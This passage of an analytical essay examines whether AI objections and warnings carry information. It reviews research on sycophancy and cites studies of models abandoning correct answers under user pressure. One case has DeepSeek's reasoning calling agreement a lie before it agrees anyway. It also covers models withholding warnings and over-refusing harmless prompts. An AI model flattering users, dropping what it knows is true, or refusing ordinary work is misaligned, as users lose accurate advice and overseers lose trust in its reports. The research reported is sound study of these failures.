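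However, an objection can be credible without going against the reward. When training rewards correct replies, a model earns the reward for a justified objection and loses it for an unjustified one. The penalty then falls only on departures from honesty, as it does in the animal signals that Lachmann and colleagues described.

The argument also has a gap even where training does reward agreement. The calculation assumed that the model was only moderately inclined to object to good plans, but a script is a much stronger habit. If a model recites a warning about medicines 99.9 per cent of the time, the odds are 999 to 1, and dividing them by nine leaves 111 to 1, which is still above 99 per cent. An objection that survives such training must have had a strong cause, but that cause could have been habit as easily as evidence.

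### How much do users reward agreement?

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than the people did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

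Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how agreement affected people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, those who got agreement also trusted the model more and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

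Participants don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery, since they often called the models that agreed with them "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but its agreement swayed them just as much.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects to the comparisons behind these results. The people who were less agreeable than the models were mostly internet strangers and advice columnists. Someone with a personal problem would more often turn to a friend or spouse, who may flatter them as much as any chatbot. The disagreeing model was also unusually harsh. In one experiment it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

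Tappin mainly disputes the conclusion that sycophantic AI is harmful, which depends on what people would otherwise have done. The choice of human comparison matters less for the finding that people rate an agreeable AI more highly, because those ratings come from people who used one kind of AI or the other. The harsh instructions matter more for that finding, because people preferred a model that supported them to one told to condemn them, and a milder objection might have lowered the model's ratings much less. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

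Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a less extreme contrast. They used different standing instructions to turn GPT-5.4-mini into an "objective" assistant, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, and kept a baseline version without such instructions. The objective assistant was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

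After statistical adjustment, participants rated the objective assistant lower than the baseline on a five-point scale, by about 0.8 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On questions about language research, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the objective assistant and 50 per cent for a neutral one. A developer who relied on such ratings would have a reason not to make the baseline more independent, but little reason to make it flatter users more.

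The less popular assistant was more accurate under pressure. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective assistant ended up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version. Without the pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the finished emails were of similar quality whichever version had helped.

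These results don't show that users punish correct objections. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, which often had no correct answer. They also couldn't separate disagreement from tone. If users were reacting mainly to bluntness, training may barely penalize a polite objection, and its survival would be weaker evidence than the argument implies.

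The ratings that models train on are also mixed. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only a minority of prompts, so they penalise disagreement on some questions but not others, and users have no way to tell which.

### Pushback that developers train in

The argument fails altogether if the developer rewards objections. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 shows that different rewards can conflict in a single model. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with its own written rules, among other things, when setting rewards. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training before the update had therefore probably rewarded some of GPT-4o's disagreement.

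Users had little chance of noticing the change from what OpenAI told them. The company expected the update to be subtle, didn't announce it in advance and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Yet the same warning, "This will probably fail", could have been much stronger evidence from the version that flattered almost everyone than from the version before it.

The flattering version also did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. Its written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but such a rule affects a model only if the developer rewards the model for following it and checks the result.

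After the withdrawal, OpenAI set out to make the model push back more. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, so changing it can alter behaviour without any training. OpenAI had already changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday after the launch, a day before it began the full withdrawal. It has also continued to revise its rules, and its release notes describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

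Instructions alone made Naveed and Fain's objective assistant disagree more, so its extra objections had not had to withstand any pressure in training. They may still have been worth hearing, since the assistant held on to correct answers much better. But the simulated user in that test always argued for a wrong or different answer, so a model that never changed its answer would also have scored well. The result can't show whether the instructions produced sincere pushback or stubbornness.

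### Caution that protects the developer

Scripted caution may serve the developer's interest, unlike testimony against interest, which is credible because it harms the speaker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, calls for a concise disclaimer when they discuss sensitive matters such as law, medicine and finance. The disclaimer should say that the model is not a professional or suggest that the user consult one. One of the document's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The survival of such a warning in training is therefore no sign that the model had particular grounds for concern.

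The rule is partly self-protective, but it also requires models to give users information. OpenAI considers it a failure if a user asks whether to buy a certain stock and the model replies only that it isn't a licensed adviser. A better reply explains that broad index funds suit most people, suggests consulting a professional and offers to set out the case for and against the stock. In another example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The recommended answer explains the most common cause and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are sudden, frequent or severe. That advice is partly a script, but the user learns from the condition which symptoms matter.

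Developers also treat unnecessary caution as a fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that OpenAI, in an expanded version of its Model Spec, moved away from extreme caution on sensitive topics and expected models to take clear positions on issues such as disinformation. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback about tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. The remaining caveats would be more informative if OpenAI had removed those attached to the safest cases, but feedback about tone and flow is a poor guide to which cases those are.

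In the bakery conversation, the user can tell some of the generic comments from the specific ones by their content. The AI would probably suggest consulting an accountant whatever the business plan, so the user learns almost nothing about this plan from that suggestion. The remark that the plan leaves out the cost of flour depends on what the owner wrote.

### Who can be held to an assertion?

Some philosophers think listeners can rely on an assertion, a statement put forward as true, because they can hold the speaker responsible for it. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) develops this idea using signalling theory, but applies it to people on social media, not to AI. On this account, speakers may assert something only if they are sincere and have suitable evidence. Listeners watch for violations and trust offenders less afterwards. They also gossip, so one lie can damage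 a speaker's standing even with people who never heard it. A reputation for accuracy, in turn, brings influence.

Someone who says "certainly" is more persuasive than someone who says "maybe", but has more to lose if the claim proves false. The bakery employee takes a slightly bigger risk by telling the director that the plan will certainly fail than by saying that it may. A running model loses nothing if the claim is false, whichever word it uses.

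An AI's developer can lose standing, as OpenAI did in April 2025 over GPT-4o's flattery. Gossip damaged its reputation quickly because anyone could see from a screenshot that the model's praise was absurd, whereas strangers can't judge a forecast about a bakery that way.

Marsili also describes how speakers protect themselves through deniability. Someone can repost a false claim and later insist that they never endorsed it. Developers can similarly blame a false answer on a known limitation of the technology. The OpenAI rules mention that ChatGPT carries a general notice asking users to check important facts. The notice applies equally to every answer, so users can't learn from it which ones to doubt, and an individual answer can still sound completely confident. Listeners also treat honest mistakes more leniently than lies, and many people would probably regard a chatbot's false statement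 as a mistake.

Nobody can hold an AI accountable for its answers, so its statements lack much of the backing that a person's assertions have. They can still be reliable, just as people trust calculators because their makers built and tested them well. Developers have some reason to build and test an AI well too, because they could lose their reputation over its errors, at least those that the public can recognise.

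### Putting money behind the answer

A developer could also promise to pay when its AI is wrong. In the invented bakery example, a fifth of all plans are bad. Suppose every bad plan fails and every good one succeeds, and that an AI approves a plan by giving no warning. Then 2.7 per cent of the plans the discerning AI approves will fail, compared with 17.4 per cent for the flattering AI. If each developer charges $1,000 for an approval and pays the owner $10,000 when an approved bakery fails, the discerning AI's developer expects to pay out $270 per approval and keep $730. The flattering AI's developer expects to pay out $1,740 and lose $740, so it would not offer this warranty. Like education in Spence's model, the warranty is informative because it costs the lower-quality sender more.

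Real forecasts would be harder to cover with a warranty. A bakery owner with a warranty has less reason to keep a struggling bakery open, and might leave out bad news to get the plan approved. The bakery could also fail because its owner fell ill. A warranty on the arithmetic in the plan would avoid most of these problems, since both sides could check the sums.

A larger problem is that the warranty covers only approvals. A developer can pay less by having its AI approve fewer plans, so the warranty rewards scripted caution. The developer can't easily offer a similar warranty for warnings, because an owner who heeds a warning never opens the bakery, and no one finds out whether it would have succeeded.

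Legal liability has the same bias. Suppose a failed bakery costs its owner $100,000, while giving up a good plan costs $25,000 in lost profit. If *p* is the chance of failure, an adviser who cared only about the owner would give a warning when

*p* × 100,000 > (1 − *p*) × 25,000,

which means when *p* is above 20 per cent. The developer faces different costs. If it gives a false reassurance, it has to compensate the owner only with some probability *q*, because most owners won't sue or won't win. Each warning, true or false, costs it an amount *c* in displeased customers. It does best by warning when

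*p* × *q* × 100,000 > *c*.

Let *c* be $20. If *q* is 1 per cent, the developer gains by warning about every plan with a risk above 2 per cent, so it favours something close to a script. If *q* is 0.01 per cent, it gains by never warning. At 0.1 per cent, its threshold is 20 per cent, which happens to match the owner's. These figures are invented, and developers set general rewards rather than making this calculation for each reply. Still, the example suggests that if a developer expects more legal trouble from medicine than from business advice, its assistant might recite disclaimers about medicine but flatter users about their business plans.

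The law can already impose large penalties in some cases. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover, and that the prohibition applies even when nobody intended the harm. But neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. The user might have consulted another chatbot, a friend or nobody, and the verdict could depend on which of these is assumed. By mid-2026 Tappin knew of no major enforcement case. The prohibition would also be poorly suited to an ordinary forecast that was simply wrong.

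Insurance could strengthen or weaken these incentives, depending on how insurers set premiums. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance removes the cost of error, and users learn nothing about a model from the fact that it is insured. If the insurer tests each model and charges more for inaccurate ones, a low premium is evidence of accuracy, because the insurer will lose money if its tests were wrong. Users would need to see the premium, and the insurer would need enough settled claims to price it well.

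A bond is money that the developer deposits with a third party and forfeits if its AI breaks an agreed standard. It deters a false message only if the forfeited sum exceeds the gain from that message divided by the chance of detection. If a false reassurance keeps a customer who is worth $20, and one in a hundred such reassurances is detected, the developer must forfeit more than $2,000 for each one detected. If only one in ten thousand is detected, the threshold rises to $200,000. When an owner abandons a good plan because of a false warning, the chance of detection is close to zero, and no affordable bond would be large enough.

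## Do AI agreement and warnings follow the facts?

The rewards used in training and the developer's legal risks suggest that an assistant will agree too readily on some subjects and warn too readily on others. Researchers can check this by changing what the user says while keeping the facts fixed, or by changing the facts while keeping the user the same. Most published tests change only what the user says, usually by having the user dispute a correct answer.

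### Climate facts under pressure

UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models on climate science and presented the results at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), they first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model sometimes abandoned a correct answer, and some endorsed false claims, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

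Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. That figure leaves out the answers that never changed, so it is not the chance that an objection succeeds. If accuracy starts at 90 per cent and falls by 33 points, the models lose roughly 30 per cent of their correct answers at the first objection and a little over a third in total, so most correct answers survive.

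False credentials and invented evidence seem to have had little effect beyond that of plain disagreement, but they were used only on answers that had already withstood it. Giving way to invented evidence isn't always sycophantic, because a model that can't look up a study has some reason to take a description of it seriously, though hardly enough to abandon a basic finding of climate science.

The models did worse when a question called for judgement. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that they were right 71 to 77 per cent of the time when deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. When they had to predict whether two climate policies would reinforce each other, interfere with each other or simply add up, Global Issues reports an average score of 33.8 per cent, about what guessing would produce. A forecast about a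 bakery is more like these questions than a textbook question.

### When models give way

In some tests, models almost never yield on plain facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight current models with extended reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user insisted on a different one for three turns. On common facts, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in only 1.3 per cent of conversations. The questions may have been easier than the climate ones, and the measure was stricter, because a model that merely became vague would not have counted as adopting the answer.

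The models adopted a user's wrong answer much more often when it was hard to check. Yang and colleagues showed this with logic puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, which pet the Dane owns. They wrote an easier and a harder question about the same puzzle. A single clue ruled out the user's answer to the easier question, but the model had to combine between 4 and 16 clues to rule out the answer to the harder one. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 per cent of conversations about the easier questions and 29.7 per cent of those about the harder ones.

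Models did much of this yielding because they didn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a puzzle by its answers before the user applied any pressure. On the harder questions, models conceded in 35.5 per cent of conversations when they couldn't find the answer, but in 3.5 per cent when they could. A concession therefore suggests that the model doesn't know the answer, which is no reason to think the user is right.

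Not adopting the user's answer is much weaker evidence that a model can solve the puzzle. Models that could solve it didn't adopt the user's answer in 96.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 64.5 per cent for models that couldn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5.

Yang and colleagues reran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at their maximum reasoning setting. With reasoning off, one had adopted the wrong answer to the harder questions in 19.2 per cent of conversations and the other in 12.5 per cent. At the maximum setting, neither model did so in any conversation, because both could now work out the right answer.

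A single rate of changed answers combines cases where the model lacked the answer with cases where it gave up a correct one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the two. Its Llama model deferred without having the answer in 41 to 42 per cent of trials and abandoned a correct answer in another 23 to 32 per cent. For its GPT model, the figures were 14 to 15 per cent and 17 to 19 per cent. Better knowledge would help the Llama model more than the GPT model, which abandoned a correct answer more often than it deferred without one.

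The style of the objection made surprisingly little difference in Yang and colleagues' tests. Plain repetition led models to adopt the objector's answer in 15.0 per cent of conversations across all the questions, and adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal made this slightly less common. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle images as well as text, flatly stating the wrong answer swayed the models more than claiming authority did. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly finds that, for short factual answers, naming a wrong answer accounts for almost all of the persuasive effect.

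*Not One Belief* also tested challenges that don't suggest another answer. These made some correct answers wrong but didn't fix wrong ones, so asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an AI. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), that question alone changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34 per cent.

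Many requests for advice have no answer that a model could check. For such requests, Yang and colleagues found that models' behaviour depended heavily on the topic. Models gave in to users who wanted an exact value for something unknowable in 8.0 per cent of conversations, to those who wanted support for one side of a contested policy in 13.1 per cent, and to those who wanted approval for a personal choice in 77.0 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they say teaches models to avoid made-up figures and political partisanship but has no similar rule about personal choices. They infer these rules from the topics and didn't examine the training itself. If they are right, a model may resist a user because of a rule about the topic, and its approval of a personal choice, such as a plan to leave a job and open a bakery, may mean only that no rule applied.

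### Longer arguments

Four turns may be too few to show how firmly a model holds its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested 17 models under repeated pressure. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, but training a raw model to be an assistant made it more sycophantic. Telling a model to answer from a third person's perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in debates. The models are now old, and the conversations lasted only five turns.

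In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to 25 turns. They had a second language model play a confident, mistaken user who is never persuaded and answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument. The opening question contained a false factual assumption in one set of conversations and a stereotype in the other. A model counted as having collapsed when it asserted the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations of each kind in which the model had collapsed by the 5th and 25th turns.

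| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of conversations in which the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own scores may be slightly off, though a human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88. All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts, which again suggests that how firm a model is depends partly on the topic.

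Most users would give up long before the 25th turn. The results for five turns are more worrying because they are far above the 1.3 per cent that Yang and colleagues found for common facts. Tang and colleagues took their questions from a collection of real misunderstandings, which are probably harder to correct than a wrong answer about civics. Their simulated user also adapted to each reply, and models collapsed much less often when a prewritten script replaced it.

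The two studies' findings on emotional appeals differ. Tang and colleagues found that these weakened the model's position most often, in 44.3 per cent of the turns that used one. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Yang and colleagues kept the wording of each demand identical and changed only what came before it, so their comparison is a better guide to a tactic's own effect.

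In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically and held to this until the 12th turn, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning before that reply, it called agreeing a lie and planned to correct the user, but the reply contained no correction. For the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the cases they analysed where the model gave in.

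Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The evidence for this is thin, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models deferred about as much when they were told the user wouldn't see the reply. But the finding shows that a reply can contradict information the model had just written down. Reasoning is therefore a weaker safeguard in a long argument than in the puzzles. In a small open model, Olmo 3, the reasoning version gave in on false facts almost as often as the ordinary version (88 per cent compared with 90) and on stereotypes more often (62 per cent compared with 44).

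### How far the newest models bend

A model can please a user without reversing its answer. It might say that a doubtful plan "could still work", which commits it to very little but sounds encouraging. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure such partial shifts. They took 349 claims about the world and wrote 32 prompts about each, from users who seemed to range from sceptical to convinced. Other language models then estimated two probabilities: *v*, how likely the user seemed to think the claim, and *c*, how likely the reply made it sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

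logit(*c*) = *α* + *β* logit(*v*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The Pander Score is the average of *β* over all the claims, multiplied by 100. They also removed prompts that contained new evidence, so that a model wouldn't lose marks for learning something.

Suppose a model's reply gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true when the user seems undecided. If the user instead seems 90 per cent sure of the claim, the user's log-odds rise from 0 to 2.2. For a model with a score of 28, the log-odds in the reply rise 28 per cent as much, to 0.62, which is a chance of about 65 per cent.

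Among leading companies' flagship models in August 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai had the highest score, 28. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So at least some recent models can discuss a claim without leaning towards the user's opinion of it.

These scores come from single questions by strangers, and an assistant that remembers its user may be less independent. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Calacci and colleagues (2025) gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. A stored profile of the user increased agreement the most, by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

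### Why a low flip rate proves little

In these pressure tests, the user was nearly always wrong. A model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly on the climate questions, the puzzles and the 25-turn arguments, provided its first answers were right. But it would be a poor adviser, because real users are often right and often know things the model doesn't.

A fair test also has to include users who are right. The table compares three AIs, using invented figures. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the AI changes its answer when the user is right divided by the probability that it does so when the user is wrong.

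| AI | Changes its answer when the user is wrong | Changes its answer when the user is right | Likelihood ratio of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pliable | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |
| Stubborn | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Selective | 10% | 80% | 8 |

A test that used only mistaken users would rank the stubborn AI first. But if the bakery's owner tells that AI the landlord has halved the rent, its forecast will almost certainly stay the same, so the owner can't use the forecast to tell whether the lower rent is enough. The selective AI's answers are much more useful, even though it gives in to mistaken users five times as often.

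The two Claude models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested may differ in a similar way. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but each model adopted a credible source's answer only about 1.3 times as often as a user's. By this measure, Opus 5 was hardly better than Sonnet 5 at telling a credible source from a user's bare suggestion.

Newer benchmarks have begun to test whether models accept correct suggestions as well as resist wrong ones. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures how well a model does both, which it calls correction selectivity. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid model could do well on the Pander Score. So could a model that gave every claim a 50 per cent chance, or one that repeated the same falsehood to everyone, because the score measures independence from the user, not accuracy.

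### What happens when developers train for warmth

Developers may make a model more agreeable without meaning to. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the AI's replies in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-70B, on the rewritten replies. The figures here come from the preprint; the final paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

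The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After statistical adjustment, the average increase was 7.4 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

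Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Two models trained the same way on cold, concise replies did about as well as the originals or better. The warmer style therefore seems to be responsible, at least in these 2024 models.

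The warm models corrected mistakes less reliably than the original models did, but both refused openly harmful requests at similar rates. Someone who saw a warm model refuse a dangerous request could therefore overestimate how reliably it would point out a mistake.

### Unneeded and missing warnings

Refusals are the easiest kind of excessive caution to count. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama 2, then Meta's newest model, refused 38 per cent of them outright when run with its standard instructions. Even if it had refused every dangerous request, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would have been only 100/38, or about 2.6. Developers have since tried to reduce needless caution, as OpenAI did when it trimmed GPT-5.3 Instant's caveats, so the 38 per cent figure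 is a poor guide to current models.

The study of declining medical safety messages mentioned earlier found medical disclaimers in 26.3 per cent of language models' answers in 2022 and in fewer than 1 per cent in 2025. On written questions, disclaimers were rarer in answers about emergencies than in answers about symptoms and treatment. If the emergencies count as the risky cases and the other questions as the safer ones, the likelihood ratio of a disclaimer is 4/14, or about 0.3, so a user would have been wrong to take a disclaimer as a sign of an emergency.

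That comparison is rough, because an ordinary question about symptoms can also involve serious danger. Losing disclaimers may not matter much if the answers still contain the warnings people need. A model could stop saying "I am not a doctor," which only describes the model, and still warn the user of danger by saying "Call an ambulance." A count of disclaimers would include the lost disclaimer but not the remaining warning.

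Missing warnings are harder to count, since a researcher first has to establish that a warning was due. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) uses the model's own judgement to establish this. Seven models evaluated people's behaviour and opinions from two Reddit forums, presented once as someone else's story and once as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism of the user's own story. They did so most when the user seemed lonely or distressed, often by becoming noncommittal instead of agreeing outright. The facts were the same in both versions, so the missing criticism depended on whose story it was. An owner afraid of losing their savings may get a gentler verdict on the bakery than a stranger asking about the same plan.

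A smaller experiment found something similar. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, simulated users with delusional beliefs, mostly in conversation with Claude Haiku 5.5. The model criticised the claims correctly when it saw them in isolation but affirmed them during a conversation. When told to be honest, it objected clearly, but the objection faded within a few turns once the user resumed the conversation. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but hasn't tested this.

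Models also omit warnings when the user asks for a piece of work instead of an opinion. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. When they repeated their measurements with requests like this, using only cases in which the truth of the assumption clearly mattered to the user, all 18 models deferred more than they had in conversation. GLM-5.2's score rose from 28 to 70, and Claude Fable 5's from 1 to 19.

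One instruction asked for a public sign and included an exaggerated figure from a contested health claim. Grok 4.6 put the figure on the sign and endorsed it. Claude Fable 5 also wrote the sign, but changed the figure to the range the research supports. The bakery's owner could have the same problem after asking an AI to write a loan application based on the sales forecast. An assistant that would have questioned the forecast in conversation may copy it into the application, and the owner could easily take its silence for approval.

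## What makes people believe a human adviser?

A bakery owner who takes an assistant's silence as approval is applying a habit learned from dealing with people. Psychologists have studied such habits since the 1940s, often by giving people the same message but telling them different things about its source. Some cues that listeners use make sense only if the adviser has something to lose, while others would work for any adviser whose record or reasons the listener can see.

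### Expertise and trustworthiness

The Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues divided a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to know the truth, and trustworthiness, the willingness to tell it.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Students read the same texts with different sources named at the end. Some believed that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class had rated trustworthy, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1 per cent had rated trustworthy.

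Across the four topics, a net 23.0 per cent of students moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 6.6 per cent when they didn't. They learned the facts equally well in both cases, so those who distrusted the source had taken in the argument without accepting it. Four weeks later, the net change was about 12 per cent for the trusted sources and 14 per cent for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their source. The main analysis covered only 61 students, but it suggests that the effect of distrusting a source can fade while people still remember the message.

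The experiment can't show which part of credibility mattered, because Oppenheimer both knew more physics than the editors of *Pravda* and had less reason to mislead Americans. *When do sources persuade* (2022) adds that well-known sources also differ in other ways, such as how familiar they are. Still, the general finding has held up fairly well. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, finds that highly credible sources usually persuade more, but that high credibility is sometimes a liability.

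Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define the two parts in more statistical terms. Expertise is how closely people think a source's reports correlate with what later checks show, as when post-mortems keep confirming a doctor's diagnoses. Bias is how far they expect the reports to fall above or below the truth. A client can correct an adviser's figures for a steady, known bias, but can't correct figures that are unrelated to what happens.

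People can doubt an adviser they consider honest if they think the adviser is biased. The psychologist Laura Wallace, quoted by Courthouse News, gives the example of a grandmother who says that her grandson is the best soccer player around. People don't believe her, but they don't think she is lying. In one of Wallace's experiments, 169 undergraduates read an invented story in which an aid worker named Roger wanted to send aid to a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own*, students who learned that Roger had worked there before found his suggestion less credible, even though they considered him trustworthy, expert and likable.

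### Speaking against one's interest

Listeners who suspect a speaker of bias can learn more from a message that goes against that bias. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued successfully for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites this result as evidence that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for suspecting a speaker. A speaker has a knowledge bias if their background has given them a distorted view of the facts, and a reporting bias if something discourages them from saying what they think. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment, in which participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk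 financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

Some participants learned whether the lawyer had previously sided with industry or with environmentalists, which suggested a knowledge bias. Others learned whether the audience was made up of company workers, or of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. This suggested a reporting bias, because a candidate who wants votes may say what the voters want to hear.

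Participants found the speech less persuasive when they could have predicted it. If the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought the speech was sincere but based on a slanted view of the facts. If the lawyer was addressing environmentalists, they thought it was insincere. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer came from industry or defended the river in front of company workers, because the facts then seemed the most likely reason for it.

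Some invented figures show why this is reasonable. Suppose a lawyer from industry would defend the river 60 per cent of the time when the facts supported doing so and 5 per cent of the time when they didn't. For a lawyer with an environmental background, the figures are 95 and 70 per cent. The industry lawyer is then 12 times as likely to defend the river when the facts support it as when they don't, and the environmental lawyer only about 1.4 times as likely, so the industry lawyer's speech is stronger evidence. This is true even if the industry lawyer loses nothing by giving the speech, as long as the listener knows which way the lawyer leans. A warning from an AI known to flatter is informative for the same reason.

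Sycophancy may sometimes be a reporting bias. But models that defer just as much when the user won't see the answer seem to have something closer to a knowledge bias, in which the user's opinion distorts the model's own estimate.

Speaking against expectations doesn't always persuade. Wood notes that several studies failed to find the predicted effects, possibly because participants never formed the expectation the researchers intended. In an experiment by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one participants had no expectations about. Wood also predicted that listeners would dismiss even a surprising position if it was too far from their own, because they wouldn't accept that the facts could explain it. An owner who is certain that the bakery will succeed might dismiss a warning for this reason.

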